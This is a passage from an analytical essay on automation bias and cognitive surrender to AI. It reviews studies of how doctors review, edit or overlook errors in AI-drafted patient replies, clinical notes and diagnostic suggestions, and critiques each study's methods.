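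Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. When an interviewer suggested to them that AI makes people "dumber", in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave replied that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He was more concerned that people might gradually lose skills, and that wrong answers made them less accurate than they would have been alone but more confident.

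In the same interview, Shaw also suggested that people who see an AI do well at structured tasks such as coding may begin to trust it on subjects where it is much less reliable. That would be automation bias in the strict sense, because their trust would exceed the AI's reliability on the new subject. None of these experiments tested this, but the film questions could be adapted to do so. Participants would first see the AI answer a series of plot questions correctly and then get its answers about colours and hairstyles. Half of them would also learn how often it gets such visual details wrong. If that half still followed its answers as often as the others did, a reasonable expectation that the answers were good could not explain their behaviour.

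## Drafts written for doctors

Doctors who answer patients with AI's help have years of training, are responsible for what they send, and can change every word. They have far more knowledge and more at stake than someone paid ten cents to answer a film question. If people accept flawed text because they lack knowledge or a reason to care, doctors should accept much less of it.

### Starting from a draft or a blank reply

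Many patients can now message their doctors through a website linked to their medical record. In the United States, the volume of these messages rose by 157% with the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

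*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examines such a system in a large Dutch academic hospital between March and June 2024. One OpenAI model sorted each patient's message into a category, such as test results or medication. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using the message and certain facts from the patient's record, including age, allergies and medicines. The doctor saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let doctors send the draft straight away.

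Neither starting point was a default, because the doctor had to pick one, but the draft became a default once she had picked it.

The 100 doctors sent 919 replies. They started 58% of them from the draft, but in more than half of those they kept almost none of it. The table groups the replies by how much of the draft remained and gives median times.

| | Started blank | Started from the draft, kept under 10% | Started from the draft, kept 10% or more |
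|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all replies | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Words in common with the draft (ROUGE-1) | 16% | 58% | 86% |
| Time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Time spent writing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |

The 10% cutoff is based on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words on which the middle group scored a median of 1%. On ROUGE-1, the other measure, the same group scored 58%, far more than the blank replies. Two counts of shared words should not differ this much for texts of roughly similar length, so doctors may have kept much of the draft in more than 25% of their replies.

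In one published example, the draft advised a patient with norovirus to send in a stool sample after three weeks. The doctor added sympathy, changed the wait to four weeks and explained what might follow if the result was high. Doctors who edit like this are using their own knowledge. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues infer from the overall pattern of use and editing that the system is safe, but they did not check the messages for errors.

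Clinicians used drafts less in earlier pilots. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024), they used an average of 20% of drafts over the first five weeks. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors spent longer reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that draft use in such pilots was low and that nearly all drafts needed edits. The Dutch figure of 58% may not be much of an increase, since 25% of replies kept at least a tenth of the draft.

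Use of the drafts also varied widely between specialties in the Dutch hospital. Neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft and oncologists 21%, although GPT-4 worked from the same instructions for both. The drafts probably suited neurology patients' questions better, since neurologists are unlikely to be that much more trusting than oncologists.

### Four drafts with errors

A hospital's usage figures cannot show whether doctors notice a dangerous draft. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation, which they published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to fictional patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors:

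- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, Medical Economics reports, and only five noticed the problem with the child's reply. The average doctor missed about two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. One doctor corrected all four.

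Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. That is at most nine doctors per draft, but at least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of review would have recorded that these doctors had checked the draft carefully.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This matches Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation, though vigilance has little time to decline over 18 messages.

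Biro and colleagues' simulation can't show how much of the problem came from the drafts, because no doctors answered the same messages without them. Some doctors would have given outdated vaccine advice anyway, and anyone can overlook a misspelling. The draft is most likely to have contributed to the mistake in the child's case. A doctor who reads the parent's message without a draft has to ask what could cause the symptoms, whereas one who has just read a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses already has an answer. The researchers also didn't test for automation bias by attributing the same drafts to a nurse.

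The artificial setting could have changed the results in either direction. More than one draft in five was flawed, probably far more than doctors see at work, which should have made them more careful. On the other hand, the patients were fictional children, so no one depended on the answers and the doctors were much less accountable for them. Participants in earlier experiments made fewer errors when they were accountable for their decisions.

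### How doctors can ignore most drafts and still miss most errors

Doctors in the early pilots left most drafts unused, while doctors in the simulation let most of the flawed drafts through. These findings are compatible because the pilot finding covers all drafts, while the simulation finding covers flawed drafts that doctors had to review.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies, 40 of which contain a serious error, and doctors base their replies on 250 of the drafts. If errors are as common in those 250 as in the rest, 10 of them are flawed. If the doctors then miss two-thirds of the errors, about seven flawed replies go out to patients. The flawed-acceptance rate is 17% when calculated from all 40 flawed drafts, but 67% when calculated from the 10 the doctors used. The first figure is lower only because it includes the 30 flawed drafts the doctors didn't use, perhaps for reasons unrelated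 to the errors.

The example assumes that doctors do not avoid flawed drafts when choosing which ones to start from. They can quickly see that a draft is too long, too formal or beside the point. An omission is harder to see, and a reply that leaves out an urgent warning may still be polite, relevant and well organised. In C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, Sarah Preum, who worked on an analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations, says that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." If so, choosing the drafts that sound right removes few of the dangerous ones. None of these hospital studies compared the error rates of the drafts doctors used with those of the drafts they ignored.

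Doctors who start from a blank reply have usually seen the draft too. At the Dutch hospital, replies started from blank shared few words with the drafts, but a doctor could still get the idea of a stomach virus from a draft without using its wording.

The drafts also save too little time to offset much checking. In the Dutch hospital, the median reply that kept a substantial part of the draft took four seconds less than one written from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, and warned that reviewing and editing might offset it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A doctor who spent an extra half-minute comparing each draft with the record would lose more time than the draft had saved. Under the checking rule, that comparison would still be worthwhile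 for symptoms that could be fatal, but a hospital that introduced drafts to save time may be reluctant to accept the delay.

### What clinicians say they check and what they change

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly letters and discharge summaries. Nearly all of these 56 used ChatGPT, so they had requested the text themselves.

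These regular users said they checked, on average, 70% of the AI's output line by line before adding it to a record. Thirty-six of them (64%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety.

Both figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Clinicians know they are supposed to check, so the 70% may be too high. The 64% includes only users who noticed an error, so it probably understates how many encountered one. Some of the 20 users who reported no errors may have overlooked them.

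Users who trusted the AI more said they checked less of its output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people careless, but checking less could also make people trust the AI more, because they find fewer of its errors. Concern about errors was about as common among regular users (73%) as among everyone else (77%), so it evidently did not keep people from using AI.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits instead of asking clinicians about them. At the University of California, Irvine, software listened to consultations and drafted parts of the medical note. The researchers compared the drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and grouped the changes into 713 edits. The table shows the share of edits that involved each kind of content. One edit could involve several kinds.

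| Content changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

These clinicians changed the medical content of the drafts as well as the wording. One draft recorded a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump", and the final note gave 500 mg. Another edit narrowed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which is more precise, though the draft was not necessarily wrong.

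The study can't show how often clinicians overlooked errors, because Guo and colleagues selected only edited notes and did not compare the final versions with the consultations. A wrong dose that nobody corrected would therefore not appear in their figures. A clinician could make nine word-level changes to a note, the average in the study, and still miss an important error, as some of Biro's doctors did.

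Still, clinicians may be better placed to correct these notes than drafted replies to patients, because they had just been in the room and could compare the note with their memory of the conversation. A doctor answering a written message has no such memory.

### Whether expertise protects

The best-known test of whether experience helps doctors catch AI errors is a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

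Experience made almost no difference to the readers' accuracy when the suggestions were right, but improved it by about 26 percentage points when they were wrong. Even so, the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestions were wrong. The figures compare only right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the readers would have done with no suggestion.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large the effects are. The review also covers a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy.

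Doctors do not always defer to AI, though. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have scored much higher if they had adopted its answers. Some may have trusted their own diagnosis over a better one, because the confidence that helps experts reject bad advice can also lead them to dismiss good advice. Others may not have asked GPT-4 the right questions.

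One experiment suggests that training helps with some kinds of error more than others. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 people mark every medical concept in a set of clinical notes and match each one to a label from a list of more than 400,000. The participants, whom the researchers call domain experts, were 14 senior medical students and four people who had only finished medical school.

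In one part of the experiment, software had already marked many of the concepts and filled in a label for each. Participants could accept a label with one click, change it or discard it. They accepted more than 99% of the correct labels, and the median participant accepted 17% of the wrong ones. Still, ten people accepted the label "persistence" for a patient's persistent cough, although the list defined it as mental perseverance.

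Participants with prefilled labels found fewer of the concepts that the software had not marked. They found a median of 58% of these concepts, while those without prefilled labels found 74%. Only three people worked without prefilled labels, so this comparison is weak by itself, but all the participants had done a similar task earlier with nothing filled in. Compared with their own earlier results, those given prefilled labels found 12 percentage points fewer of these concepts on average, while those still working without them found 4 points more.

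The participants didn't notice the change, and all of them said the prefilled labels made it easier to find the rest. One reported, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated", but had found 63% of such concepts in the first part and only 37% in the second. The Romanian clinicians' estimates of their own checking may also be unreliable.

The participants were therefore good at avoiding commission errors but poor at avoiding omission errors. The students in the flight simulator had the same weakness after training. Biro's doctors also did badly when something was missing from the draft, although they missed the other errors nearly as often. An expert can disagree with a wrong label, but she will notice a missing warning only if she thinks of it herself, and she has little reason to try when the page already looks complete.

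Skill at the task did not predict who would be misled. The participant who accepted the most wrong labels (58%) had been more accurate than average in the first part, and the one who accepted the fewest (8%) had found fewer concepts than average. But all 18 were at about the same stage of training, so the experiment can't show what effect 20 years of practice would have. The prefilled labels also slightly raised the total number of concepts people found, just as the flight-simulator aid helped its users overall.

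### A chatbot that left no trace in doctors' notes

The main evidence against automation bias among practising doctors comes from a trial in two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot asked about symptoms, then wrote a report for the specialist that included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists read each report for an average of 15 seconds. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot without help from staff than for those who had not used it.

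To find out whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers took 876 of their notes and trained a program to tell which ones came from consultations with a report. It scored 0.57 on F1, a measure where 1 is perfect. About two-thirds of the notes came from such consultations, so tossing a coin would have scored about the same. The researchers also found no significant differences in the histories and examinations specialists recorded, or in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments they listed. They call the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

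This is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the specialists were treating real patients. But the researchers had them read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't copy it into their notes. In effect, the specialists could read the AI's text but started with a blank note. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a doctor starts from a draft, with the AI's text already in the record.

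The test could also have missed an influence on what the specialists decided. If the chatbot is usually right, a doctor who adopts its diagnosis writes much the same note as one who works it out alone. The notes would differ only when the chatbot is wrong, and a program would struggle to learn a few mistakes scattered across 24 specialties from several hundred notes. Counting diagnoses would not reveal the mistakes either, because a doctor who replaces the right diagnosis with the chatbot's wrong one still records one diagnosis. The researchers could have checked the program's sensitivity by inserting chatbot diagnoses into some of the other notes and seeing whether it found them.

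Experts who compared the reports with the notes also found that about 24% to 31% of the notes had no entry for the item being compared. Where there was an entry, it agreed with the report at least 92% of the time. The specialists may have followed the chatbot, or both may have recognised common illnesses. The same specialists saw patients with and without reports, so any habits they picked up from the chatbot could have appeared in both sets of notes.

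The specialists' own answers suggest that the reports played some part in their thinking. Seventy-two of the 111 found the chatbot useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. This doesn't show automation bias, because a doctor can sensibly consider a suggested diagnosis and then examine the patient.

A better test would have every patient talk to the chatbot but show the report to the specialist in only half the cases. The researchers could then compare how often the notes agreed with the report when the specialist had read it and when they hadn't. Planting errors in real patients' reports would be unethical, but experts could find the chatbot's own mistakes afterwards. If those mistakes appeared in the notes more often when the specialist had read the report, the report would be the likely cause.
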